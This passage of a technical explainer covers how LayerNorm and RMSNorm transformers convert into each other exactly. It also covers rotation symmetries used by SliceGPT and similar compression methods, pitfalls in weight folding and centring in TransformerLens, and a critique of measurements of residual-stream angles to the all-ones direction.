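The conversion can also be exact during training. Both groups keep the original weights W, compute with PW, and apply the gradient updates to W. W then receives the same gradient as in the LayerNorm model, because the step from W to PW multiplies the gradient by P in the backward pass, just as LayerNorm's mean subtraction does.

Dropout breaks this equivalence during training because it sets randomly chosen coordinates to zero and scales up the rest, which can give a zero-mean vector a nonzero mean. For example, if dropout at a rate of one half removes only the third coordinate of (1, 0, −1, 0), the result is (2, 0, 0, 0), with mean 0.5. LayerNorm would subtract that mean, but RMSNorm would not. Dropout is off at inference, so we can still convert a finished model exactly.

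### One dimension fewer, one dimension more

A zero-mean vector of width d contains only d − 1 independent numbers, because the last coordinate is minus the sum of the others. Jiang and colleagues use this to shrink the stream. Their compressed variant, CRMSNorm, stores the first d − 1 coordinates and divides them by

√((x_1² + … + x_{d−1}² + (x_1 + … + x_{d−1})²) / d + ε),

where the squared sum stands in for the missing coordinate. For (2, 0, −2, 0) the model stores (2, 0, −2), and the divisor is still √2. Each row of the reading weights has its last entry subtracted from all its entries, which makes the last one zero. The row (3, 0, −1, −2) from the GPT-2 example becomes (5, 2, 1), and its product with (1.41, 0, −1.41) is 5.66, as before.

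CRMSNorm is not quite an RMSNorm of width d − 1, because dropping a coordinate changes the vector's length and the divisor has to correct for it. We can avoid the correction by choosing better coordinates. Take d − 1 vectors of length 1 that are perpendicular to each other and to **1**, and make them the rows of a matrix B. Then BBᵀ is the identity matrix and BᵀB = P. The vector y = Bx lists the coordinates of Px along the new axes, and its length is the same as that of Px, √d · s. Its mean square is slightly larger than s², because we now average over d − 1 coordinates:

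r(y)² = d s² / (d − 1).

Solving for s² and putting the result into LayerNorm's denominator gives

Px / √(s² + ε) = √(d / (d − 1)) · Bᵀy / √(r(y)² + ε′), where ε′ = dε / (d − 1).

The right side is an RMSNorm of width d − 1, followed by multiplication by a constant and the fixed matrix Bᵀ. We can fold both into the reading weights, so a LayerNorm model of width d is equivalent to an RMSNorm model of width d − 1. For GPT-2 XL, this reduces the width from 1,600 to 1,599. The constant is about 1.0003 at that width, but the conversion is inexact without it.

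For d = 4, we can take the rows of B to be (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 and (1, −1, −1, 1)/2. Then x = (3, 1, −1, 1) becomes y = (2, 0, 2), whose squared length is 8, the same as that of Px. RMSNorm gives (1.22, 0, 1.22), and multiplying by the constant √(4/3) gives (1.41, 0, 1.41). Multiplying by Bᵀ then gives (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0), which is LayerNorm's output for x.

To go from RMSNorm to LayerNorm, we need an extra dimension for the subtraction to delete. Let z be the stream of an RMSNorm model of width d. Take a matrix C with d + 1 rows and d columns, whose columns have length 1, are perpendicular to each other and each sum to zero. The vector x = Cz then has width d + 1, zero mean and the same length as z, so

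s(x)² = d r(z)² / (d + 1).

If LayerNorm uses ε′ = dε / (d + 1), its output before gain and bias is

Cz / √(s(x)² + ε′) = √((d + 1) / d) · Cz / √(r(z)² + ε).

Multiplying by Cᵀ and by √(d / (d + 1)) recovers the output of the original RMSNorm. The full set of changes is below, with W_eff = W_in G as before. Embeddings and output biases change like the writing weights, and the unembedding changes like the other reading weights. The readers' biases do not change.

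| | LayerNorm of width d to RMSNorm of width d − 1 | RMSNorm of width d to LayerNorm of width d + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stream | y = Bx | x = Cz |
| Writing weights | B W_out | C W_out |
| Reading weights | √(d/(d − 1)) W_eff Bᵀ | √(d/(d + 1)) W_eff Cᵀ |
| New ε | dε/(d − 1) | dε/(d + 1) |

The two columns describe the same equivalence, with d shifted by one. At equal width, conversion generally works only from LayerNorm to RMSNorm. A LayerNorm model of width d is also an RMSNorm model of width d with one direction left empty. An RMSNorm model can write to and read from all d directions, whereas LayerNorm passes on at most d − 1 of them. Llama-3-8B, with a width of 4,096, would in general need a LayerNorm model of width 4,097. This argument covers conversions that change the coordinates by a fixed linear map. It doesn't rule out a LayerNorm model of width 4,096 that makes the same predictions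 with quite different weights.

*LEMON* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2023) derives the same kind of constant for a different purpose, widening a trained model without changing the function it computes. The method fills the new coordinates of each stream vector with the vector's mean in a LayerNorm model, and with zeros in an RMSNorm model. When the new width is less than double the old, both versions multiply ε by the ratio of old width to new, and the gain by the square root of that ratio. For example, in a LayerNorm model, x = (3, 1, −1, 1) becomes (3, 1, −1, 1, 1), so the mean stays at 1 and the variance falls from 2 to 8/5. Multiplying the gain by √(4/5) cancels the effect of the smaller divisor.

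GPUs are often slow with odd widths, so Jiang and colleagues suggest training the compressed variant at the original width d, which makes it equivalent to a LayerNorm model of width d + 1.

### Why RMSNorm allows more rotations

The difference of one dimension also appears in the symmetries of the two norms. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, meaning QᵀQ = I. Multiplying by Q rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, so r(Qx) = r(x). For RMSNorm without a gain this gives

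RMSNorm(Qx) = Qx / r(x) = Q RMSNorm(x).

We can therefore rotate the whole stream and undo the rotation in the reading weights. We multiply the embeddings, writing weights and output biases by Q on the left and the reading weights by Qᵀ on the right, which leaves every logit unchanged. We have to fold the norm's gain into the reading weights first, because scaling the coordinates by unequal amounts does not commute with rotation.

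LayerNorm commutes with far fewer rotations. It sends **1** to zero, so if it commutes with Q it must also send Q**1** to zero. That makes Q**1** a multiple of **1**, and since Q preserves length, the only options are **1** and −**1**. Conversely, if Q**1** = ±**1**, then

QPQᵀ = I − (Q**1**)(Q**1**)ᵀ / d = P,

so PQ = QP, and LayerNorm without gain or bias commutes with Q. Reordering the coordinates is one such transformation. Flipping the sign of a single coordinate is not, although RMSNorm commutes with that too. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same reason for the difference: mean-centring singles out the all-ones direction.

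You can check this by hand by adding the row (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 to the top of B. This gives a 4 × 4 orthogonal matrix Q, which maps **1** to (2, 0, 0, 0) and x to (2, 2, 0, 2).

| Norm | Normalise, then rotate | Rotate, then normalise |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | (1.15, 1.15, 0, 1.15) | (1.15, 1.15, 0, 1.15) |
| LayerNorm | (0, 1.41, 0, 1.41) | (0.58, 0.58, −1.73, 0.58) |

A rotation that keeps **1** fixed acts only on the hyperplane perpendicular to it, which has d − 1 dimensions. LayerNorm at width d therefore allows the same rotations of the centred stream as RMSNorm does at width d − 1, as their equivalence implies.

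The symmetry holds up well numerically. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage et al., 2026) uses it to stop people who train a model together from collecting a full copy. The system repeatedly multiplies random matrices into the weights, so that pieces taken at different times don't fit together. After 10,000 such changes to Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) had moved by less than 0.01 at 32-bit precision. Some of the matrices are not rotations and change vector lengths, so the system adds a matrix inside the norm to restore the right scale.

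### SliceGPT

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos et al., 2024) uses the rotation symmetry to make trained models smaller. It deletes coordinates from the stream, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. In the original coordinates, deleting just a few of the columns with the smallest norms raised perplexity into the thousands. SliceGPT therefore rotates the stream first, so that as much of it as possible lies along a few coordinates.

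A LayerNorm model's residual stream can't be rotated arbitrarily without changing the model's predictions, so Ashkboos and colleagues first convert the model to RMSNorm, using the same centring and gain folding as in GPT-2. They then run sample text through the model and compute the principal components of the normalised stream, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the stream's squared length lies along each. They rotate the stream to make these directions the coordinate axes, so that deleting the last coordinates loses as little of the stream as possible. The rotation doesn't change the predictions, so any loss of accuracy comes from the deletion.

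SliceGPT can delete one dimension from a converted LayerNorm model without changing its output. The centred stream has no component along **1**, so **1** is a principal component with an eigenvalue of exactly zero. Removing it reduces the width from d to d − 1 but doesn't affect the normalisation, because SliceGPT's RMSNorm divides by the vector's length and keeps the factor √d separate. A model trained with RMSNorm isn't guaranteed to have a direction with a zero eigenvalue.

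At a slicing level of 25 percent, perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, rose from 9.33 to 9.68 for OPT 66B and from 3.32 to 4.60 for Llama-2 70B. Without further training, the models kept 99 and 96 percent, respectively, of their average score on five question-answering and reasoning tasks. Ashkboos and colleagues found OPT easier to compress than Llama-2 at every size they compared. The single free dimension can't explain this difference, since OPT 66B has thousands of other dimensions. Ashkboos and colleagues attribute it to how the stream is spread over its principal components.

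SliceGPT makes the residual stream harder to decompose. The principal components differ from layer to layer, so Ashkboos and colleagues use a different rotation for each sublayer. If Q_1 and Q_2 are the rotations for two successive sublayers, the model must multiply the stream by Q_2 Q_1ᵀ between them. Before adding up the components' outputs, an analyst must multiply each one by all the later matrices of this kind. With a single rotation for the whole model, the stream remains a plain sum of those outputs.

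Other compression methods use the same symmetry. Like SliceGPT, *QuaRot* (2024) first absorbs the gain into the neighbouring weights. It then rotates the stream so that the model can run with 4-bit numbers. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) searches for rotations that make the weight matrices easier to compress, and treats SliceGPT as a special case. LayerNorm is RMSNorm applied to Px, so the linear map comes before RMSNorm, although *ProcrustesGPT* describes LayerNorm as a linear transformation of RMSNorm.

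## Folding in models trained with RMSNorm

In a model trained with RMSNorm, such as Llama, nothing removes the mean of the residual stream before a component reads it. The norm usually has no bias to fold. Gain folding and vocabulary centring, two of the edits that researchers make to GPT-2, remain exact, but centring the reading or writing weights changes the model's predictions.

### Edits that stay exact

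Gain folding works exactly as in GPT-2. The folded weights are W_eff = W_in G, and a component that reads the stream through an RMSNorm computes W_eff x / r + b_in.

An RMSNorm with gain (2, 1, 1, 1) feeds a neuron with input weights (0.5, 2, 0, 1). For x = (3, 1, −1, 1), the root mean square r is √3, and the normalised vector x / r is (1.73, 0.58, −0.58, 0.58). Multiplying it by the gain gives (3.46, 0.58, −0.58, 0.58), whose dot product with the weights is 3.464. Folding the gain into the weights gives w = (1, 2, 0, 1), and w · x / r = 6 / √3, which is also 3.464.

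In newer architectures, the gain must be folded into more matrices. Llama's MLP is gated, meaning that it has two input matrices and multiplies the output of one by a function of the output of the other. Both matrices take the norm's output as input, so the gain must be folded into both. Mixture-of-experts models have many MLPs, called experts, in each layer and a small matrix, the router, that picks a few of them for each token. The gain would have to be folded into the router and every expert's input matrices. This is mathematically possible, but TransformerLens skips folding for these models and logs a warning.

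A gain in front of a linear layer can always be folded into that layer, so it adds nothing to what the model can express. In *Parametric or Nonparametric RMSNorm?*, Lingle calls the gain seemingly redundant in this position. The open model OLMo has no gain to fold. But the gain may still help training. Lingle cites the follow-up study OLMoE, in which a LayerNorm with a learned gain did better than one without. Folding is therefore safer for a finished model than for one that will train further.

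Vocabulary centring carries over, as does value-bias folding in models that have value biases, because neither depends on the norm.

### What centring deletes

Let w be a row of the reading weights with the gain already folded in. Splitting x into Px + m**1** gives

w · x / r = w · Px / r + m (**1** · w) / r.

The first term comes from the part of the stream perpendicular to the mean direction. The second is the sum of the row's coordinates multiplied by m / r. LayerNorm deletes m**1** before the row reads anything, which is why the sum of w has no effect in GPT-2. In the example, w · Px is 2 and the coordinates of w sum to 4, so

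3.464 = 1.155 + 2.309.

Two thirds of this neuron's input comes from the mean direction.

Centring the reading weights replaces w with Pw = (0, 1, −1, 0). This deletes the second term and leaves the first alone, so the neuron receives 1.155. Centring the writing weights replaces x with Px. This also deletes the second term, but it changes the first as well, because the norm now divides by the root mean square of Px, which is s. The neuron receives

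w · Px / s = 2 / √2 = 1.414.

Making both edits also gives 1.414, the value LayerNorm would have produced. Centring the writing weights therefore in effect replaces every RMSNorm in a pre-norm model with a LayerNorm, without retraining the model.

For a whole matrix, the same split is

W_eff x / r = W_eff Px / r + (m / r) W_eff **1**.

The lost term is always a multiple of W_eff **1**, the vector of W_eff's row sums, and only its coefficient m / r depends on the token. We could centre the reading weights and add the lost term to the bias if m / r were the same for every token, but training with RMSNorm doesn't guarantee that.

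Attention keys are almost an exception. Centring the key weights subtracts from each attention score an amount proportional to m / r at the attended token. If m / r were equal across those tokens, each score would change by the same amount and the softmax would cancel the change. But Llama rotates its queries and keys by angles that depend on position, so the amount would still vary with the distance between the two tokens.

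The formula gives the full error only for the first component that reads a centred stream. The GPT-2 proof works layer by layer because centring changes only the mean of each sublayer's write. In an RMSNorm model, centring changes the first sublayer's write in directions other than **1**, and later layers read that error.

### When the mean is small

A small m / r does not make centring safe. Write c = m / r. Since s / r = √(1 − c²), dividing by s instead of r multiplies the first term by

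1 / √(1 − c²) ≈ 1 + c² / 2.

The scale error is second order in c, while the lost term, c(**1** · w), is first order. In the table below, Px = (2, 0, −2, 0) and w = (1, 2, 0, 1) stay fixed and only the mean shrinks.

| m | m / r | True value | After centring the writing weights | Lost term | Scale error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.577 | 3.464 | 1.414 | 2.309 | 0.260 |
| 0.1 | 0.071 | 1.693 | 1.414 | 0.282 | 0.0035 |
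| 0.05 | 0.035 | 1.555 | 1.414 | 0.141 | 0.0009 |

Halving the mean m from 0.1 to 0.05 halves the lost term and cuts the scale error to a quarter. At m = 0.1 the scale error is negligible, but the neuron loses about a sixth of its input.

This w is a hard case because it points mostly along **1**. For a row of random entries with mean zero, **1** · w and w · Px / s have the same typical size, so the lost term is typically about m / s times the first term. With m / r at 0.1, such a row loses roughly a tenth of its input. Rows that training has aligned with **1** lose more, and rows that sum to zero lose nothing.

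### How TransformerLens handles RMSNorm

The code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/*, which predates version 3, uses one folding function for both LayerNorm and RMSNorm. For RMSNorm, it switches off bias folding and reading-weight centring. For any model that doesn't use LayerNorm, it skips writing-weight centring and gives a warning. It runs vocabulary centring for both norms.

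This handling is right, but it means that loading GPT-2 and Llama with the same default call edits them differently. The call folds the gains in both models but centres the weights only in GPT-2. A comparison of weight norms across the two has to allow for this difference.

A few models use LayerNorm inside the layers and RMSNorm before the unembedding, and the library's `final_rms` setting is for these. According to a comment in the code, they result from a "dumb bug" in the author's old training code for SoLU models (SoLU is an activation function meant to make neurons easier to interpret). We can centre the reading weights inside the layers because a LayerNorm precedes them. The unembedding receives the mean, so its rows must keep their sums. The writing weights must also stay uncentred, because everything they add to the stream reaches the final norm.

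When `final_rms` is on, the older code correctly skips writing-weight centring, but its folding function still wrongly centres each unembedding row over the width. By the error formula, this centring removes m(**1** · u_t) / r from the logit of token t, where u_t is the token's row with the gain folded in. The softmax cancels the change only if all the rows have the same sum. Results from these models with folding on are worth rechecking.

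*TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) introduced the version 3 loader, TransformerBridge, which applies none of these edits by default. This prevents accidental centring when loading Llama, but it also leaves the gain in the norm, which is easy to forget. The bridge has a method that looks up a token's direction in the unembedding, and its documentation warns that the result is misleading if the user hasn't folded the norm first.

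The opt-in call, `enable_compatibility_mode`, has separate flags for writing-weight centring and vocabulary centring, but none for reading-weight centring, which is part of the folding step. The bridge's code checks for logit soft-capping before it processes the weights, but it doesn't check for RMSNorm and passes the flags to the `ProcessWeights` class. According to that class's TransformerLens reference page, users should disable bias folding and weight centring in the folding function for RMSNorm.

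TransformerLens' user guide, *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, recommends the mode for direct logit attribution and for measuring residual-stream norms, without mentioning RMSNorm. It justifies the second use by saying that centred weights give the stream "a meaningful zero". That makes sense for GPT-2, where the mean has no effect on the output, but Llama's components read the uncentred stream. With an RMSNorm model, it is safest to pass `center_writing_weights=False` explicitly and check the logits afterwards.

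### Gains stored as an offset from one

Google's Gemma checkpoints store the gain minus one, and the norm adds the one back when it runs. Modular's RMSNorm function, documented in *max.experimental.nn.norm.rms norm*, has a `weight_offset` parameter for this, which should be 1.0 for Gemma-style norms and 0.0 otherwise. One advantage of this format is that weight decay, which pulls stored parameters towards zero during training, pulls the gain towards one.

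In this format, the example's gain of (2, 1, 1, 1) is stored as (1, 0, 0, 0). The correct fold adds one to each stored number before multiplying. Without that step, the neuron's original weights (0.5, 2, 0, 1) become (0.5, 0, 0, 0), and the neuron receives 0.87 instead of 3.46.

Resetting the norm after folding can also introduce an error. If the software still adds one to the stored values, they have to be set to zero. Setting them to one would leave a gain of 2, doubling the input to every component that reads the norm's output.

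It also helps to do the addition at 32-bit precision. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 1 to a stored value of 0.001 gives exactly 1 and the learned adjustment disappears.

Gemma applies a separate, easily missed scaling factor, multiplying each token embedding by √d before adding anything else to the stream. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/architecture_adapter.py* gives this as an example of a transformation to apply before the usual weight processing. At a width of 4,096, the factor would be 64. Any comparison of the length of a stored embedding with that of an MLP's write to the stream has to include it.

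### Norms on a layer's output

Gain folding moves the gain forward into the next linear map. This doesn't work for a norm placed on a sublayer's output, such as the second norm in Trinity Large. If the sublayer's output is y = W_out h, the write to the stream is

G₂ y / r(y),

where G₂ holds the gain of this output norm. The next operation is an addition to the stream, and later components read the sum. Folding G₂ into their weights would rescale everything else in the stream as well.

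Folding the gain backwards into W_out fails too, because the norm computes its scale before applying the gain. Suppose y = (3, 1, −1, 1) and the gain is (2, 1, 1, 1). The correct write is (3.46, 0.58, −0.58, 0.58). If we multiply W_out by the gain and remove the gain from the norm, the norm receives (6, 1, −1, 1) and returns (1.92, 0.32, −0.32, 0.32).

The problem is clearest when the gain is uniform. Trinity's output gains start at 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. Rescaling the whole input to RMSNorm doesn't change its output, so RMSNorm would cancel the gain if it were folded into W_out. In a 64-layer model at initialization, every write would then be eight times too large.

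The gain of an output norm belongs to the writing side, and we have to keep it explicit. An analysis of the weights alone should use G₂W_out, which gives the write up to a positive factor 1 / r(y) that changes from token to token. If the sublayer has no output bias, the overall size of W_out is uninformative, because doubling the whole matrix leaves the write unchanged.

OLMo 2 has norms only on the outputs of its sublayers, so its query, key and value matrices act directly on the unnormalised residual stream, with no gain before them. A folding routine that assumes pre-norm would multiply the output gain into these matrices, even though that gain is applied after the sublayer. TransformerLens therefore switches off gain folding for OLMo 2. If a model of this kind has a separate norm before the unembedding, we can still fold that norm's gain into the unembedding by hand.

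Some models also normalise queries and keys inside the attention layer. These norms act on each head's vectors after the reading weights, so they don't interfere with folding the gain of the norm in front of the layer. Their own gains can't be folded back into the query and key matrices, for the same reason as with G₂.

### Lengths, cosine similarities and composition scores

Some analyses use only the weights, such as computing the length of a neuron's input weights, the cosine similarity between two neurons, or a composition score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced to estimate how strongly one attention head feeds another. The composition score has the same form as Wang's coupling coefficient. Whether to centre the weights first depends on the norm the model was trained with.

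Under LayerNorm, the mean component of a weight vector is arbitrary. The neurons w = (1, 2, 0, 1) and v = (1, 0, 2, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.33, which suggests that they are mildly similar. After centring, they become (0, 1, −1, 0) and (0, −1, 1, 0), with a cosine of −1. Behind a LayerNorm, these neurons always receive opposite inputs, such as 1.41 and −1.41 for x. Adding 10 to every coordinate of both original vectors would raise their uncentred cosine to 0.99 without changing any output. The cosine of uncentred weights therefore depends partly on their arbitrary means, so the weights have to be centred before they are compared.

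After an RMSNorm, the same two neurons receive 3.46 and 1.15 for x. Centring would make them look like opposites, which they are not. The table compares the two treatments, using the embedding e = (4, 3, 2, 3) from the GPT-2 example.

| Measure | Mean component kept (correct for RMSNorm) | Mean component removed (correct for LayerNorm) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of w | 2.45 | 1.41 |
| Length of e | 6.16 | 1.41 |
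| Cosine similarity of w and v | 0.33 | −1 |
| Composition score of e and w | 0.86 | 0.50 |

The rotation symmetry of RMSNorm gives another reason not to centre. Rotating the stream preserves the lengths, cosines and composition scores of the full, gain-folded weights, but not those of centred weights, because centring after the rotation deletes a different direction of the original stream. With the 4 × 4 rotation matrix Q from the conversion section, w becomes (2, 1, −1, 0) and x becomes (2, 2, 0, 2). Their product divided by r is still 3.464, but centring the rotated row gives 1.732, while centring the original gave 1.155. The result after centring therefore depends on a choice of coordinates that has no effect on the model.

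The mean component may have little effect in practice, even when we keep it. A row's sum affects its output only in proportion to m / r, which a measure based on weights alone can't take into account. We can still report how much of the measure comes from the mean direction. For example, the squared length of w is 6, of which 4 lies along **1** and 2 is perpendicular to it. A result that depends mostly on the part along **1** needs support from the model's activations.

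Gurnee and colleagues centred GPT-2's weights partly so that cosine similarities would average zero. In an RMSNorm model, weights that share a component along **1** can have an average cosine well above zero. Subtracting the mean would correct the average, but the cosines would then leave out that component. It is better to keep the full vectors and compare each cosine with the distribution over many pairs of neurons from the same model.

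The gain has to be folded into the reading weights before any of these measurements, with either norm. The composition-score function in TransformerLens's bridge uses the weights as they are, so with the new defaults it omits the gain for both GPT-2 and Llama. Both models need folding, and only GPT-2 then needs centring.

Even a processed LayerNorm model can contain an uncentred matrix. In a model with gated MLPs, the older folding function in TransformerLens folds the gain into both MLP input matrices but centres only one. The model's predictions are still correct, but the gate matrix keeps its arbitrary component, so its row lengths aren't comparable with those of the other matrix.

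### Comparing logits before and after

Comparing the model's logits on the same text before and after the edits catches most of these mistakes. In TransformerBridge, the first run has to come before the edits, because TransformerLens changes the weights in place and the only way to restore them is to reload the model.

Vocabulary centring shifts the logits, so the test has to either leave it off or compare log-probabilities. The same guide attributes the mismatch between processed logits and Hugging Face's to folding, but vocabulary centring causes it.

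The test should compare the whole probability distribution at many positions, because wrongly centred weights can leave the top prediction unchanged and have little effect where m is near zero. If the distributions differ, applying the edits one at a time can identify the cause. TransformerLens automates this in `transformer_lens.benchmarks.granular_weight_processing`, which tests each edit alone and in combination.

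Rounding also produces differences. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a standard deviation of about 0.002 in the logit errors for Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, running at half precision. Small errors can change which expert the router picks, which amplifies them. Repeating the comparison at 64-bit precision helps separate rounding from a wrong edit. Rounding error should shrink by a factor of several hundred million compared with 32-bit precision, whereas an error from centring stays the same size.

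You can tell which norm a model uses by adding a multiple of **1** to the stream just before one of its norms, which changes the output of an RMSNorm but not of a LayerNorm.

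## How much of the residual stream lies along the mean direction

Centring an RMSNorm model causes an error proportional to m / r, the cosine of the angle between a residual-stream vector and **1**. Gupta and colleagues measured this angle in seven trained models. The average was close to 90 degrees in six of them, including both RMSNorm models, and they concluded that LayerNorm's mean subtraction is redundant. That conclusion is reasonable for choosing a new model's norm, but it doesn't settle whether we can centre an existing model's weights, because m / r can be large at individual tokens even when the average angle is close to 90 degrees.

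### Angles in seven trained models

Gupta and colleagues ran one million tokens from Wikipedia articles through each model and stored the vectors before and after every norm. They reasoned that subtracting the mean would be worthwhile if the vectors had a large component along **1**, either before the norm in LayerNorm models or in RMSNorm models, where nothing removes it.

The version Gupta and colleagues published in March 2026 plots the angles layer by layer, with error bars for the spread. An earlier preprint of their paper has a table of averages over all layers, with a standard deviation for each.

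| Model | Norm | Width | Angle before the norm | Angle after the norm in front of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | LayerNorm | 1,600 | 101.48 ± 3.20 | 89.95 ± 1.30 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | LayerNorm | 2,048 | 89.63 ± 1.84 | 88.85 ± 1.82 |
| Pythia-1.4B | LayerNorm | 2,048 | 89.88 ± 1.84 | 88.74 ± 1.81 |
| GPT-J 6B | LayerNorm | 4,096 | 88.74 ± 1.68 | 89.59 ± 1.69 |
| Pythia-6.9B | LayerNorm | 4,096 | 89.27 ± 1.58 | 89.02 ± 1.57 |
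| Llama-2-7B | RMSNorm | 4,096 | 89.47 ± 0.15 | 89.48 ± 0.14 |
| Llama-3-8B | RMSNorm | 4,096 | 90.01 ± 0.15 | 90.15 ± 0.15 |

Before the norm, the average angle to **1** is within 1.3 degrees of 90 for every model except GPT-2 XL. GPT-2 XL's average is 101.48 degrees, which has a cosine of −0.20, so about 4 percent of a typical vector's squared length lies along **1**. The preprint gives an average vector length of 237 for this model, so the mean of the coordinates is roughly −1.2 and their root mean square is about 5.9. Gupta and colleagues mention the exception in their results but still claim in their abstract that all LLMs operate perpendicular to **1**.

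The last column is less informative than it looks, because these measurements were taken after the gain and bias were applied. We can tell because GPT-2 XL's normalised vectors have an average length of 21, whereas before the gain and bias it would be √1600 = 40. For the LayerNorm models, any deviation from 90 degrees in this column therefore comes from the gain and bias.

### Why GPT-2 XL can have a large mean

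Nothing in a LayerNorm model fixes the mean of the residual stream. Shifting the stream along **1** doesn't change the loss, so its gradient with respect to the stream is perpendicular to **1**. Plain gradient descent would therefore leave the column means of each sublayer's output matrix at their initial values.

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, can move those means anyway, because it rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately. For example, the gradient (3, −1, −1, −1) sums to zero, but Adam's first step reduces it to roughly its signs, (1, −1, −1, −1), which sum to −2. So the mean can drift without affecting any prediction.

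GPT-2 XL's offset is therefore not evidence that the model uses the mean direction. The near-perpendicular averages in the other four LayerNorm models are also weak evidence about RMSNorm, because LayerNorm removes the mean before any component reads the residual stream. Llama-2 and Llama-3 are the informative cases because their training could have put something useful along **1**.

### What an average of 90 degrees can hide

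Vectors can make an average angle of 90 degrees with **1** even when each has a component along **1**, because components of opposite sign cancel in the average. For example, x = (3, 1, −1, 1) makes an angle of 54.7 degrees with **1**. If we keep its mean-centred part, Px = (2, 0, −2, 0), but change its mean from 1 to −1, we get (1, −1, −3, −1), which makes an angle of 125.3 degrees with **1**. The two angles average 90 degrees, but a third of each vector's squared length lies along **1**.

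LayerNorm gives the same output for both vectors, so the neuron with row w = (1, 2, 0, 1) receives 1.41 each time. After RMSNorm, it receives 3.46 for the first vector and −1.15 for the second. A model could therefore use the mean direction to separate two groups of tokens even if the average angle between its residual vectors and that direction is 90 degrees.

A better measure is the mean of c² over tokens, where c = m / r is the cosine between a token's vector and **1**. Squaring stops positive and negative cosines from cancelling in the mean, and c² is the share of the vector's squared length that lies along **1**. A cosine of 0.1 gives a share of 1 percent and changes the scale by only half a percent.

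Near 90 degrees, the cosine is almost equal in size to the deviation from 90 degrees in radians. The mean of c² is then approximately

(average angle − 90°)² + (spread of the angle)²,

with both terms in radians. For GPT-J, the average is off by 1.26 degrees and the spread is 1.68 degrees, or 0.022 and 0.029 radians. The squares add up to 0.0013, so about 0.13 percent of the squared length lies along **1**.

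### The random baseline

We can compare these shares with the share expected along a random direction. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared cosines between any vector and a set of d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/d. A random direction therefore has a mean squared cosine of 1/d with the vector. Positive and negative cosines are equally likely, so their mean is zero and their standard deviation is 1/√d. At d = 4,096 the standard deviation is 1/64, or 0.0156, which corresponds to a spread of 0.90 degrees around 90.

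The next table applies this baseline to the preprint's numbers, on the assumption that its standard deviations describe variation between tokens.

| Model | Reported spread | Random spread | Share of squared length along **1** | Random share, 1/d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 3.20° | 1.43° | 4% | 0.063% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 1.84° | 1.27° | 0.11% | 0.049% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.84° | 1.27° | 0.10% | 0.049% |
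| GPT-J 6B | 1.68° | 0.90° | 0.13% | 0.024% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.58° | 0.90° | 0.09% | 0.024% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.15° | 0.90° | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.15° | 0.90° | 0.0007% | 0.024% |

GPT-2 XL has more than sixty times the random share along the mean direction. The other LayerNorm models have two to six times the random share, which is still very little.

The Llama values have an oddly small spread of 0.15 degrees, a sixth of what random vectors would give. The preprint claimed that Llama's vectors are closer to perpendicular to **1** than those of the LayerNorm models, with a much smaller variance. It did not explain what the standard deviations were taken over, and the published paper drops both the table and the claim.

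The standard deviation may describe variation between averages, which would be much smaller than variation between tokens. Llama's tokens may also share a large common component, which would make their angles similar. I would not rely on the 0.15 for anything precise, but even if the true spread were ten times larger, only about 0.07 percent of Llama-3's squared length would lie along **1**.

For a row of reading weights with random entries, centring would remove a term about 1.6 percent as large as the rest of the row's input at the random baseline, and 0.3 percent as large at a spread of 0.15 degrees.

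### Paired training runs

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether perpendicularity depends on the norm used in training. They trained models with GPT-2's architecture at 70M, 160M, 410M and 1B parameters, one with LayerNorm and one with RMSNorm at each size. They trained both versions on OpenWebText with the same settings. They saved checkpoints every 1,000 steps up to step 10,000 and every 10,000 steps after that, then measured angles on one million Wikipedia tokens as before.

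The average angle was 90 degrees at every checkpoint, with either norm. GPT-2's architecture alone therefore doesn't produce the offset in GPT-2 XL, though that model's size or training might.

As a control, they measured angles to two random vectors, one with the same length as **1** and one with a different length. These angles also averaged 90 degrees. Length doesn't affect an angle, so the control only tests two random directions. That is too few to tell whether **1** is unusual, especially if the stream is concentrated in a small part of the space, because the share along a random direction then varies a lot from one direction to the next. A few hundred random directions would give a distribution to compare **1** with.

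The training runs were also short. The 1B models trained for 50,000 steps on batches of 64 sequences of 1,024 tokens. If 64 is the total batch size, they saw about 3.3 billion tokens, or roughly three per parameter. Models trained for longer might develop a use for the mean direction that these runs don't show.

### Is the subtraction redundant?

At the random baseline, LayerNorm has as much to remove along **1** as it would along any other direction, although Gupta and colleagues write that it has nothing to remove at inference. A neuron whose unit-length input row points along **1** receives √d · c, which has a typical size of 1 at the baseline, the same as for a unit-length row in a random direction. An RMSNorm model could therefore store a feature along **1** just as it could along any other direction.

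The measurements support the weaker claim that **1** isn't special. If trained models don't accumulate a large mean, there's little reason to include a step that removes it. This agrees with Zhang and Sennrich's translation results.

Whether an analyst can centre Llama's weights depends on how centring affects the model's predictions, which cannot be determined from angles alone. The direct test is to centre the residual stream in a trained RMSNorm model, measure the change in loss, and compare it with the change from removing the stream's component along random directions instead. Gupta and colleagues report no such test.

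The angles also don't justify replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm in a trained model without centring it first. In GPT-2 XL, the output of each row of reading weights would shift by about −0.2 times the sum of the row's coordinates, which training never constrained. Centring the writing weights makes the replacement exact at any angle, so in that sense LayerNorm's mean subtraction is redundant regardless of what Gupta and colleagues measured.

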